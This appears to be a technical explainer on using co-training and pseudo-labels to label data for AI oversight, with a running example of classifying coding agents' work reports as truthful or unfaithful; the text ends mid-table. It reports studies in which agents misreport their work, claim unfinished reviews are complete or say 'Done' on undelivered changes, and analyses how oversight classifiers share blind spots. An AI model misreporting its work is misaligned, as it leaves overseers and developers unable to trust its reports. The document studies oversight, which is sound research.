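# Co-training on Two Views of a Model to Generate Pseudo-Labels for AI Oversight

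## Background: co-training, pseudo-labels and the shortage of labels for oversight

Co-training is a machine-learning method for when labelled examples are few and unlabelled ones are plentiful. It needs two different descriptions, or views, of each example. A separate classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) learns from each view, and each classifier then labels new examples for the other to learn from. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced the method as a way to sort web pages.

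AI oversight has a similar imbalance. An overseer, the person or model that judges whether a system's output is acceptable, can carefully check only a few of the system's many outputs. Pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model produces and training treats as true, could supply the missing labels if enough of them were correct. Co-training is one way to produce them, and AI systems offer several candidate views, including the text they write and their internal numerical states.

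### Why oversight is short of labels

Developers train language models to behave well mostly by using human judgements of their outputs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, describes the limits of this approach in its research agenda. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* states that people cannot reliably judge AI behaviour in every situation a system might meet. Outputs such as complex code and scientific analyses can take too long or be too difficult to evaluate accurately, according to UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*.

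Labels for oversight are scarce partly because of the volume of AI output to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many proposed code changes, automated review covered more of the changes than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, but those counts include only the faults that somebody noticed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more mixed figures for public AI projects on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that carried no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was a median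 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

More reading time does not always help, because the text alone may not show whether a model complied with an instruction. In the experiment reported in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of AI sessions and tried to distinguish real compliance from false or partial compliance using only the text. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 compliant responses. Their agreement was only slightly above chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.130, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experiment was small and deliberately hard, so the score of zero is closer to a worst case than to a typical reviewer's score.

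Then there is persuasion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people two-choice questions on science, logic and probability and let them discuss five of the questions with a language model. When participants never learned the correct answers, a consistently wrong model still won them over 48% of the time, against 38% for a consistently right one. When they did learn the answer after each conversation, the figures became 21% and 67%. The feedback that protected them was in effect a supply of true labels, which is the thing an overseer lacks. (The questions were hard. An earlier group of students averaged 47% on them, about what guessing would give.)

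Unlabelled material is easy to find. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands for a programmer. They used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, and that share grew over time. The count excludes false reports that no developer challenged.

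### Pseudo-labels and self-training

Self-training, in which a classifier learns from labels it produced itself, is the oldest way to use unlabelled data. According to *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022), the technique dates to work by Scudder in 1965. The term "pseudo-label" comes from a 2013 paper by Lee, and the labels are called "pseudo" because they are only "pseudo-correct" compared with the ground truth.

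The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes the procedure. A classifier first learns from the labelled examples, then predicts labels for the unlabelled ones. The algorithm moves some of these examples, usually those with the most confident predictions, into the training set. A new classifier learns from the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats until no unlabelled examples remain.

Wrong pseudo-labels mislead the model and the errors accumulate, as *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) notes, and current work on language models still has to deal with this problem. Suppose a classifier has learned from a handful of examples the rule that an agent's report is truthful if it mentions many passing tests. When a false report mentions many passing tests, the classifier labels it truthful with high confidence, and training on that label strengthens the bad rule.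 Keeping only confident labels doesn't prevent this, because the classifier is confident in just these cases and the loop contains no other source of information that could contradict it.

The survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025) describes self-training as a single model refining its own pseudo-labels, and co-training as using pseudo-labels from one view to supervise models trained on other views.

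### The 1998 algorithm and experiment

Blum and Mitchell wanted a program that could find, for instance, all the faculty or course home pages at a university without making people label thousands of pages. A web page has two natural descriptions. One is the words on the page, and the other is the words in the links to it from other pages, which somebody else has usually written.

Either description can indicate what kind of page it is. The phrase "my advisor" in a link suggests that the linked page is a faculty page, as does the phrase "research interests" on the page itself. A program that knows only the first clue can follow "my advisor" links, treat the linked pages as probable faculty pages, and learn which words they contain. It can then use those words to find more faculty pages, and learn new link phrases from the links to them. Some of its guesses will be wrong, but if the wrongly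 labeled pages have no vocabulary in common, the errors act as scattered noise that the page-word classifier can average out. The formal argument assumes that each view is enough to determine the label and that the views are independent of each other given the label.

Blum and Mitchell saw Yarowsky's 1995 work on ambiguous words as a forerunner of co-training. One such word is "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. A word tends to keep one meaning throughout a document, so the document's identity serves as one view and the neighbouring words as the other.

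Their algorithm runs as follows, with the settings they used:

1. Take a small labelled set and a large unlabelled set, and draw a pool of 75 pages at random from the unlabelled set.
2. Train one classifier on the page words of the labelled set and another on the link words.
3. Let each classifier pick from the pool the one page it most confidently labels positive and the three it most confidently labels negative. (The ratio roughly follows that of the data.)
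4. Add the chosen pages to the labelled set, each with the label its classifier gave it.
5. Refill the pool with eight random pages and go back to step 2, for 30 rounds.

Blum and Mitchell got worse results when they let the classifiers choose from the whole unlabelled set instead of from the small pool. They suspected that a small pool forces the classifiers to choose more representative pages. Both classifiers also train on the same growing set, so each learns from its own picks as well as the other's, and the original algorithm therefore includes some self-training.

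For the experiment they used 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities, which people had labelled by hand. The task was to recognise course home pages, which made up 22% of the total. In each of five runs they set aside 263 pages for testing and gave the algorithm 12 labelled pages, three of them course pages. The algorithm received the other 776 pages without their labels. Both classifiers used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, and a combined classifier multiplied their probabilities.

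| Test error | Page words | Link words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| After co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Thirty rounds of eight picks add at most 240 pseudo-labelled pages to the original 12, so pseudo-labels could outnumber trusted labels twenty to one by the end. The combined error still fell by more than half. The link-word classifier hardly improved, however, and Blum and Mitchell thought this might be because links contain so few words.

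They called these results preliminary, and the experiment covers only one data set and one category. It also lacks a comparison with self-training, which matters for oversight. The baseline was trained on the 12 labels alone, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit came from the second view and how much came from having pseudo-labels at all.

### A running example: is the agent's report true?

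When a coding agent finishes a job, it writes a report of what it did, and the developer often reads little else. Suppose an overseer wants to know which reports are truthful, and has 200 trusted labels (checked well enough to count as correct) and 20,000 unchecked reports.

The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, produced trusted labels of this kind for 435 reports from real sessions. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and the record of the agent's actions, and a second verified the result. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what they supported. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. At that rate, about 74 of the 200 reports with trusted labels would be unfaithful, as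 would about 7,400 of the unlabelled ones.

The rate depends heavily on the task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked the transcripts to see which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, the final response was misleading, either because the agent claimed a full review or because it didn't mention the skipped files. Misleading reports of incomplete reviews therefore occurred in about 55% of all runs.

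A case from Yang and colleagues shows why such labels are hard to produce. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its branch and reported "Done." It had done all of those things, but it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request the user cared about tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy, so the changes had not been delivered as requested. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to object, and even someone who read the log would have needed to know where the branch was supposed to go to notice the error.

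One reason to test pseudo-labels on this example is that a machine checker for it already exists. A procedure meant for outputs that people cannot check should first be shown to work on outputs that they can. The checker, FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on the model GPT-6 Astra, reads the report and the log together. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These figures are not fully reliable, since Yang and colleagues warn that their own annotations may share errors with the detector.

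### Views of the report and views of the judge

For the 20,000 reports, an overseer could look for two views in either of two places.

Using two views of the item being judged is closer to the web-page example. One classifier sees only the text of the model's report, and the other sees only the action log. The log may well show that the model skipped a test or never opened a file. The report is less certain to be useful, because a false "Done" reads exactly like a true one.

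The alternative is to take two views of the judging model. A language model reads the report and the log together, and the overseer observes both the model's written verdict and its activations, the internal numbers the model computes in reaching that verdict. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, turns these numbers into a label.

The two views can differ a great deal. In a logic test reported in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored 50.0% at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones, while a probe on its activations reached 89.8% on the same trials. This shows that a model's activations can carry information its answers leave out, but not that the two views make separate mistakes. Both come from one network, so if the model has misunderstood the log, the misunderstanding may well appear in both.

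The question is whether either pair of views can label the 20,000 reports without spreading the errors the views share. When both views give a report the same wrong label, nothing flags the error, and the label enters the training data as if it were well supported. Large-scale shared error is a realistic worry. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of separate models judge the same claims and found that, in the worst case, 37% of the claims both models accepted were false.

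UK AISI has called for research on "consistency training", its name for methods that train a model to give consistent answers without using human labels. It cites a 2025 method by Wen and colleagues that came close to the results of supervised training, but warns that some consistency training methods could produce misaligned models. It also asks for evidence on when these methods work, how large the remaining errors are, and whether an adversary could exploit them. The same questions apply to co-training, because training two views to agree is a form of consistency training.

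No published work appears to have co-trained two views of a single model to label oversight data, so the evidence has to come from related work. *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (2022) is encouraging because the trained models often did better than the pseudo-labels they had learned from, even though the views were highly dependent on each other. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025), large language models supplied pseudo-labels for co-training two smaller ones on tasks such as sorting news stories and product reviews, where people can easily check the answers. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied conditions closer to those of oversight. They tested methods for eliciting true answers from a model with no labels, or with labels only for easier questions,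 and none performed reliably on data built to resemble real use. They add that where no correct labels exist to test against, such a method can keep failing unnoticed until the failure is catastrophic.

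## What the two views must satisfy for co-training to work

For co-training to work, each view must carry enough information to predict the label, and the two views must differ enough that a classifier trained on one can sometimes label an example that the other classifier can't. Since 1998, theorists have mostly worked on weakening the second requirement. The weakest version they found requires very little of the data, but it also requires a strong assumption about the classifiers.

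### Sufficiency and compatibility

Blum and Mitchell write an example as a pair (x1, x2), where x1 is its description in the first view and x2 its description in the second. Sufficiency means that some function f1 of the first view and some function f2 of the second both give the correct label on every example that can occur:

f1(x1) = f2(x2) = the true label

Examples on which f1 and f2 disagree therefore have probability zero. Blum and Mitchell call any pair of functions with this property "compatible" with the data.

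Compatibility makes unlabelled examples useful. A learner needs no labels to check whether two functions agree, so it can discard every pair that disagrees on the unlabelled data. If few pairs remain, the learner can use a few trusted labels to choose among them.

For the coding agents' reports, sufficiency would mean that the text of a report and the action log are each enough to determine whether the report is truthful. The text is not enough if two agents both write "Done." and only one of them is right. The log is better, but it may omit what the user wanted, as with the agent that pushed its branch to the wrong repository. The problem is worse if the views are instead the judging model's written verdict and its activations. A one-word verdict determines the correct label only if the model is always right or always wrong, and such a model could be used without co-training.

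Blum and Mitchell draw the condition as a graph with two columns of nodes, one node on the left for each possible x1 and one on the right for each possible x2. A line joins two nodes if an example with those two descriptions can occur. Under sufficiency, the nodes at both ends of a line have the same label, so all the examples in a connected component (a group of nodes linked by chains of lines) must share one label.

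Suppose wording A occurs with log patterns 1 and 2, and wording B with log patterns 2 and 3. A trusted label for one report with wording A and log pattern 1 then determines the labels of all four combinations, because labels carry over between combinations that share a wording or a log pattern. But the wording "Done." occurs with the logs of both truthful and false reports, so it connects two components that should be separate, and a label carried through it will be wrong for one of them.

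The number of components determines how many trusted labels a learner needs if it uses only deduction. After m labels on random examples, the probability that it can't deduce the next label is the sum of P(1 − P)^m over all components, where P is a component's share of the examples. If the 20,000 reports fell into 1,000 equal components, 200 trusted labels would leave about 82% of the reports undecided, compared with less than 2% for 50 equal components.

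Extra unlabelled examples reduce the number of separate components in the data, because each one may connect two groups that had looked separate. Blum and Mitchell consider a case where each view has N descriptions, half of them positive, and all permitted combinations are equally likely. On the order of N log N unlabelled examples are then enough to show that there are only two components. A rote learner with a single view would need on the order of N labels.

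### Conditional independence

The 1998 paper's second condition is that, once the true label is known, one view tells nothing further about the other. Formally, for every pair of descriptions that can occur together,

Pr(x1 | x2) = Pr(x1 | f2(x2))

and the same holds with the views exchanged. For the reports, this means that among the unfaithful ones, someone who had read the log would be no better at guessing the wording of the report than someone who hadn't. The same would have to hold among the truthful ones. Raw text and raw logs clearly violate this, since an agent that has changed a database will tend to write about databases whether or not its report is true.

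Blum and Mitchell proved that if the two views are conditionally independent, unlabelled data alone is enough to improve a weak predictor on the first view to any desired accuracy. The weak predictor must flag a reasonable share of the examples, and those it flags must be positive somewhat more often than examples in general. The theorem also requires that some algorithm can learn the second view's function from labels that contain random errors.

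For example, suppose that 7,400 of the 20,000 reports are unfaithful, and that the phrase "should now work" appears in 2,000 reports, 1,200 of them unfaithful. The phrase is a poor detector, because it misses 6,200 unfaithful reports and flags 800 truthful ones. But if an overseer uses it to label the logs, then under conditional independence it flags about 16% of every kind of log that belongs to unfaithful reports and about 6% of every kind that belongs to truthful reports. Given enough logs, a classifier can find the boundary between the 16% region and the 6% region, which is also the boundary between unfaithful and truthful reports.

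The proof needs only that the two error rates, one for positive examples and one for negative ones, add up to less than 100%. Here they are about 84% and 6%. Independence makes these errors harmless. If agents wrote "should now work" mostly after long sessions, long logs would be flagged more often, and the classifier would learn to recognise long sessions.

In a footnote, Blum and Mitchell explain why their assumption is less plausible than it looks. Under conditional independence, every description of a positive example in one view can occur with every description of a positive example in the other, and the same goes for negative examples. The graph therefore has exactly two components. Since each component must have a single label, only four labellings are compatible with the data:

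- the true labelling
- the true labelling reversed
- all examples positive
- all examples negative

In other words, the assumption means that the unlabelled data already contains almost the whole answer.

Unlabelled data can't distinguish among these four, because all of them fit it perfectly. It can be used to divide the reports into two groups, but not to tell which group is unfaithful. In the ideal case, two trusted labels are enough to settle this, provided one is for an unfaithful report and the other for a truthful one. A real division will contain mistakes, but a few trusted labels are still usually enough to tell which group is which. If the two groups match the truth for 90% of reports, a majority vote of five random trusted labels will correctly identify the unfaithful group about 99% of the time.

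Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, in *Supervised Learning and Co-training*, cite an earlier result that one labelled example is enough under these assumptions if unlabelled examples are plentiful. They asked how much of this saving comes from the assumptions alone. Without the assumptions, the number of labels needed grows as d/e, where d measures how flexible the classifiers are and e is the target error. With two conditionally independent views and no unlabelled data, it grows as √(d1·d2/e), where d1 and d2 are the flexibilities of the classifiers in the two views. For a flexibility of 10 in each view and a target error of 1%, these formulas give 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The assumptions therefore save many labels even without unlabelled data, and an overseer whose views are dependent can't count on that saving.

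### Disagreement as a limit on error

The 1998 theorem doesn't tell the people running co-training how accurate their classifiers have become. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, derived a limit on the error that they could calculate from unlabelled data. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard framework for proving that a learner will usually end up with a small error.)

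In their setting, each classifier can give a label or express no opinion. Take the examples to which the second classifier gives a particular label and on which the first has an opinion, and let d be the share on which the first gives a different label. With so much unlabelled data that sampling error is negligible, the bound becomes

error of the first classifier ≤ d / (1 − 2d)

Here "error" means the share of examples the first classifier gets wrong, among those that are truly in that class and that it labels at all. Disagreement of 5% limits the error to about 5.6%, and disagreement of 10% limits it to 12.5%. Disagreement of 50% or more gives no limit. The condition must hold for each label separately, which excludes two classifiers that agree only because they call every report truthful. With finite data, the bound also includes a sampling term, which is larger for more complex classifiers.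 As with the four labellings, Dasgupta and colleagues still need a few labelled examples to determine which label belongs to which group.

The key step of the proof concerns the examples that the second classifier calls unfaithful. Some of them really are unfaithful, and when the first classifier errs on one of these, the two disagree. This gives

Pr(they disagree | second says "unfaithful") ≥ Pr(truly unfaithful | second says "unfaithful") × Pr(first errs | truly unfaithful)

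Strictly, the last factor should be the probability that the first classifier errs on unfaithful reports that the second correctly called unfaithful. Conditional independence lets the proof drop the condition on the second classifier's output. When it holds, the two classifiers' outputs are related only through the label, so they can't agree strongly unless both contain information about the label.

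Suppose instead that each log ends with a copy of the report. The log classifier can learn to rely on the same reassuring phrases as the text classifier, and both can label the same false reports truthful. The measured disagreement could be zero while 30% of the labels were wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues describe the independence assumption as "at best only approximately true in practice". They suggest that later work could allow slight dependence between the views and include it in the bound.

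### Weak dependence

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, relaxed conditional independence to a condition called weak dependence. In the form given by Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, it requires a fixed number α greater than zero such that

Pr(S2 | S1) ≥ α · Pr(S2)

for every set S1 of descriptions of positive examples in the first view and every such set S2 in the second. Knowing the wording of an unfaithful report may make some kinds of log less likely, but never by more than a factor of 1/α. If 10% of all unfaithful reports have logs with a skipped test, and α is 0.2, then at least 2% of the unfaithful reports with any given wording must have such logs.

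This is enough to let a classifier learn from an unrepresentative group. Suppose a log classifier trains on the unfaithful reports that contain one phrase, and misses 1% of them. The logs it misses can be at most five times as common among all unfaithful reports as among those with the phrase, so it misses at most 5% of all unfaithful reports. One round of training in which one view teaches the other can therefore succeed under weak dependence, as it can under full independence.

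Weak dependence is still a demanding condition, because it fails whenever some wording never occurs with some kind of log. For example, a report about a database migration won't come with a log that contains only edits to a website's colours, so no α above zero satisfies the condition.

### Expansion

If one round were enough, Blum and Mitchell's algorithm wouldn't need 30. Balcan and colleagues looked for a condition that would explain why co-training proceeds in rounds, and found one that is much weaker than either form of independence. They call it expansion. Restrict attention to the positive examples, here the unfaithful reports, and consider where each classifier is confident that a report is unfaithful. The data is ε-expanding, for some ε above zero, if

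Pr(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε · min[Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident)]

Suppose that both classifiers are confident on 1,000 of the 7,400 unfaithful reports, neither is confident on 6,000, and exactly one is confident on the remaining 400. Since 400 is 0.4 times 1,000, the condition holds here for any ε up to 0.4. The classifiers can learn something new from those 400 reports, because one classifier can label each report for the other. If there were none, training would stop with 6,000 reports still unlabelled. Formally, the inequality must hold for every pair of confident sets, not just for one moment in training. Balcan and colleagues note that a few exceptions may do no harm if training is unlikely to run into them.

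In the main illustration from Balcan and colleagues, the examples in each view fall into n clusters of equal size, and all the examples in a cluster have the same label. Under conditional independence, an example from a given positive cluster in the first view could come from any positive cluster in the second. Balcan and colleagues instead link each cluster to only three clusters in the other view. Weak dependence fails because most pairs of clusters never occur together. But labels can still spread. One labelled example settles the label of its whole cluster, and that label spreads to the three linked clusters in the other view. From each of those it can spread to two more clusters in the first view, and so on.

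Whether the labels reach every cluster depends on how the links are arranged. The data is expanding if the links form an expander graph, in which every group of clusters has many links leading out of it. A random arrangement with three links per cluster is very likely to have this property, but groups of reports may not be linked this way. If reports about Python projects only came with Python logs, and reports about websites only with website logs, a label from one group could never reach the other, and each group would need its own trusted labels.

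A second example shows how similar the two views can be. Each view is a list of d numbers, and the second list is a copy of the first with one randomly chosen number redrawn. The positive examples are those whose numbers all lie within certain ranges. Although the views are almost identical, the data is still expanding, with ε proportional to 1/d. This matters because two views of a single model are bound to have a lot in common. Strong dependence between views doesn't by itself rule out co-training, but it can slow the process and makes the proof depend more on its other assumption.

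The theorem gives the number of rounds. Let ρ be the share of positive examples on which at least one classifier is confident at the start, and let e be the error that the overseer will accept at the end. If the data is ε-expanding, co-training reaches that error, with high probability, in a number of rounds of order

(1/ε) · log(1/e) + 1/(ε·ρ)

In each round, both classifiers train on every example that at least one of them was confident about, and both become confident about nearly all of these. Expansion guarantees that this set is noticeably larger than the set both were confident about before. The set both are confident about therefore grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε/2 per round until it covers about half the positive examples. After that, the number of positive examples left uncovered shrinks steadily.

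When the data set expands weakly, with an ε of 0.1, the guaranteed growth is 5% a round. A procedure that starts out confident on 2% of the unfaithful reports could then need almost 70 rounds to reach half of them. At this ε, the proof also requires each classifier in every round to miss no more than about 0.06% of the examples it has just trained on, if the final error is to be 5%. These are worst-case figures, and real training may go faster.

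### Classifiers that are never confident and wrong

Balcan and colleagues' proof also assumes that the classifiers, which may output "positive" or "don't know", are always right when they output "positive". For oversight, this is the hardest assumption to accept. The proof therefore needs a much stronger condition on the learning algorithm than the 1998 theorem did, though a much weaker one on the data.

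Some simple algorithms meet this requirement. Suppose the positive examples are exactly the points inside some rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. A learner can draw the smallest such rectangle around the positive examples it has seen. This rectangle can't extend beyond the true one, so every point inside it is positive. The guarantee depends on the learner knowing in advance that the positive class is such a rectangle.

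Nobody knows the shape of the class "unfaithful report" in this way, and a language model doesn't restrict its judgements to cases it can prove. Even FaithDetector, Yang and colleagues' checker, was wrong about roughly 9% of the claims it flagged. Some of those flags may have been low-confidence, so a stricter threshold would probably remove some of the errors, but the theorem requires removing all of them.

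An overseer couldn't confirm this from the trusted labels either. Suppose a classifier were confident and right on all 200 reports with trusted labels. Its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 300 confident errors among the 20,000 unlabelled reports.

Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, make a related criticism of the usual practice of passing on the most confident labels. They point out that confident choices are not guaranteed to be better than random ones without strong assumptions about how confidence relates to correctness. For their main bounds, they assume that each classifier picks examples at random.

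Expansion is much less useful when a classifier can be confident and wrong. The links that carry correct labels from one view to the other can also carry wrong ones, as Balcan and colleagues found in a rougher analysis of noisy views. Expansion describes how far labels will spread, so an overseer needs other evidence that the labels are correct.

### Which conditions are necessary

These theorems give sufficient conditions for co-training to work, but it may also work when those conditions don't hold. Wang and Zhou (2010), in *A New Analysis of Co-Training*, looked for a necessary condition. They describe each view as a graph of the examples, with a link between two examples if that view gives enough reason to think they share a label. They then merge the two graphs, keeping every link that appears in either. Co-training can label every example only if a chain of links in the merged graph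 connects each unlabelled example to a labelled one.

If every link joins two examples that share a label, this condition is also enough. If some links are wrong, then for each example, labelled examples from the correct class must also have more influence than those from the wrong class. Unlike expansion, the connection requirement doesn't set a minimum number of examples that must be available to learn from in each round, as long as there are some.

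An overseer can check for connections before training, because the check depends only on which reports have trusted labels, not on what the labels are. Wang and Zhou tried this on Blum and Mitchell's web pages, using only the words on the page. They randomly split the words into two artificial views ten times and chose the split that connected the most unlabelled pages to labelled ones. In their analysis, the original graph had 27 separate components, compared with 13 for a random split and 9 for the chosen one. Co-training with the chosen split always had a lower error than the single view, and nearly always a lower error than co-training with a random split. The check can't show whether the connections are right, which is the harder question for an overseer.

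Co-training can work without two separate views. In *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (2007), Wang and Zhou proved that one view can be enough if the two learners differ sufficiently, for instance by using different learning algorithms. Their 2017 paper quantifies the difference needed. Its bounds guarantee that both classifiers improve in the first round only if their initial disagreement exceeds each one's error rate plus half the other's.

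If both classifiers start with an error rate of 15%, they must disagree on more than 22.5% of the reports. With only two possible labels, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so shared errors reduce the disagreement. They must therefore both be wrong on fewer than 3.75% of the reports. In general, when the two error rates are equal, less than a quarter of each classifier's errors may be shared. Independent errors would meet this condition here, since they would coincide on only 2.25% of the reports. Co-training may still help when more of the errors are shared, but this guarantee no longer applies.

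Most of the theory also assumes sufficiency, but a 2009 blog post, *The redundancy of view-redundancy for co-training*, argues that conditional independence makes it unnecessary. In the "should now work" example, the log classifier could learn from the flags because their errors fell evenly across the logs in each class, which would still be true if some logs were ambiguous. Each view could then yield the best classifier that its information allows, and multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities (with a correction for how common each label is) would combine the information from both views.

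The two views must differ, but a view that can't always determine the label may still be useful. If the second view is an exact copy of the first, both can be sufficient to determine the label, but each classifier only receives labels it could have produced itself, so this is just self-training and the second view adds nothing.

In 2017, Wang and Zhou analysed insufficient views without assuming independence. They assume a weaker link between confidence and correctness than Balcan and colleagues do. A confident classifier must agree with the best possible classifier for its view, which may itself be wrong. Wang and Zhou also assume that every example can be labelled confidently from at least one view. Given enough unlabelled data, the error after training is at most slightly higher than the share of examples that at least one of the two best classifiers gets wrong.

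This is a weak guarantee when one view is much less informative than the other. Suppose the best possible text classifier is wrong on 20% of reports, the best possible log classifier is wrong on 5%, and both are wrong on 2%. At least one is then wrong on 23% of reports, which is roughly the theorem's upper limit on the error. The best log classifier alone would do far better, although 200 trusted labels may not be enough to find it.

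## How agreement between views can amplify a shared error

To keep wrong labels out of the training data, an overseer could accept a pseudo-label only when both views give it. This filter removes mistakes that only one view makes, but it can't remove a shared error, where both views give the same wrong label.

### How precise the agreed labels are

With yes/no labels, the value of the filter depends on two numbers. One is e, the error rate of each view. The other is r, the error correlation, which measures how far the two views' mistakes fall on the same examples. If b is the probability that both views are wrong, the definition of correlation gives

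r = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e))

and therefore

b = e² + r·e(1 − e)

When r is 0, the views are both wrong only as often as chance predicts. When r is 1, they are always wrong together.

Both views are right with probability 1 − 2e + b, because subtracting the two error rates removes the shared errors twice and b has to be added back once. With only two possible labels, two wrong views must also agree with each other. The agreement rate is therefore

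(1 − 2e + b) + b = 1 − 2e + 2b

and the agreement precision, the share of agreed labels that are correct, is

1 − b / (1 − 2e + 2b)

For the 20,000 coding-agent reports and two views that are each wrong 10% of the time, the formulas give:

| Error correlation | Agreed labels | Wrong agreed labels | Agreement precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,400 | 200 | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 17,300 | 650 | 96.2% |
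| 0.5 | 18,200 | 1,100 | 94.0% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 90.0% |

As the two views' errors become more correlated, the views agree on more labels, but a larger share of those labels is wrong. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 adds 1,800 agreed labels, and 900 of them are wrong. Half are wrong because, if each view's accuracy stays fixed, an extra report that both views get wrong means one fewer mistake by each view alone. Two disagreements are therefore replaced by one report that both views get right and one that both get wrong. At a correlation of 1, the views always agree, so the filter removes no labels.

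The agreement rate alone is therefore weak evidence of the labels' accuracy. Two views that agree on 91% of the reports might each be wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, which leaves 1,100 wrong labels. They might also each be wrong only 4.7% of the time, with uncorrelated errors, which leaves about 45. An overseer who sees only the unlabelled reports can't tell which case applies.

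If the views have different error rates, the sum of those rates replaces 2e in the agreement rate. With more than two possible labels, two wrong views may give different wrong labels, so the filter catches some errors that it would miss with only two. The formula also works best when applied to each true class separately. Views that miss many unfaithful reports but rarely flag truthful ones will have correlated errors overall, even if their errors are independent within each class.

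### A shared blind spot

A correlation doesn't show which reports the shared errors fall on. Suppose that 5% of the reports are of a kind that both views always get wrong, perhaps like the earlier case of the branch pushed to the wrong repository. On all other reports the views make independent mistakes, and each view's total error rate is still 10%.

Each view is then wrong on the 1,000 reports in the blind spot and on another 1,000 of the remaining 19,000, or one in 19. Outside the blind spot, both are wrong on 19,000 × (1/19)², or about 53 reports, and both are right on about 17,053. Including the blind spot, the views agree on about 18,105 reports, and about 1,053 of the labels they agree on are wrong.

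The filter has reduced the share of wrong labels from 10% to 5.8%. It has removed about 947 of each view's 1,000 errors outside the blind spot, but none of the 1,000 inside it, where both views make the same mistake. The blind spot's share of each view's errors has therefore risen from half to about 95%.

Real models share blind spots of about this size. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on the same set of items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item in the whole set. Answering "contradiction" too often accounted for 51% of the shared errors.

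Retraining can raise agreement between the views without fixing their shared error. Suppose both views learn from the agreed labels, and their independent error rate outside the blind spot falls from one in 19 to one in 100. Inside the blind spot they learn nothing new, because they already agree on the labels there. The views now agree on 98% of the reports, up from 90.5%, but about 1,002 agreed labels are still wrong, compared with 1,053 before. The correlation between their errors rises from 0.47 to 0.83. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem in a mathematical model of two language models that reward each other for matching answers. Both models settle on a wrong answer if their initial chances of being right add up to less than 100%.

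### How training spreads wrong labels

Co-training can also spread errors beyond the reports where the views first made them. In Blum and Mitchell's graph, a wrong seed label spreads through its connected component as far as a correct one would. Suppose the 20,000 reports form 200 components of 100 reports each. If the only trusted label in a component is wrong, all 100 reports get the wrong label, and the two views agree on every one. A second trusted label in the same component could expose the mistake, but if 200 trusted labels are placed at random, about 37% of the components will have only one trusted label.

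Wrong labels can also leak from one class into the other. In their rough analysis of this problem, Balcan and colleagues give up the requirement that confident classifiers are never wrong. They assume that on a share η of the examples the two views point to different classes, as when a truthful report uses the wording of an unfaithful one. They then follow three quantities from round to round:

- coverage (c), the share of unfaithful reports that at least one classifier confidently calls unfaithful
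- opposite coverage (o), the share of truthful reports that at least one classifier confidently calls unfaithful
- purity, the share of all reports called unfaithful that really are

In each round, coverage and opposite coverage change as follows, up to a maximum of 100%:

new c = c + ε·c(1 − c) + η·(increase in o)

new o = o + ε·o(1 − o) + η·(increase in c)

The middle term is growth through expansion, which is fastest when about half the class is covered. The last term is the leak between the classes.

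The table shows the results of iterating these equations with ε = 1 and η = 0.01. Half the reports are unfaithful. At the start of training, 1% of the unfaithful reports are covered and no truthful reports are flagged. For accuracy, a report counts as "truthful" if neither classifier flags it.

| Round | Coverage | Opposite coverage | Purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.04% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
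| 4 | 14.9% | 0.3% | 98.0% | 57.3% |
| 6 | 47.5% | 1.7% | 96.6% | 72.9% |
| 8 | 92.4% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| 9 | 99.5% | 13.9% | 87.8% | 92.8% |
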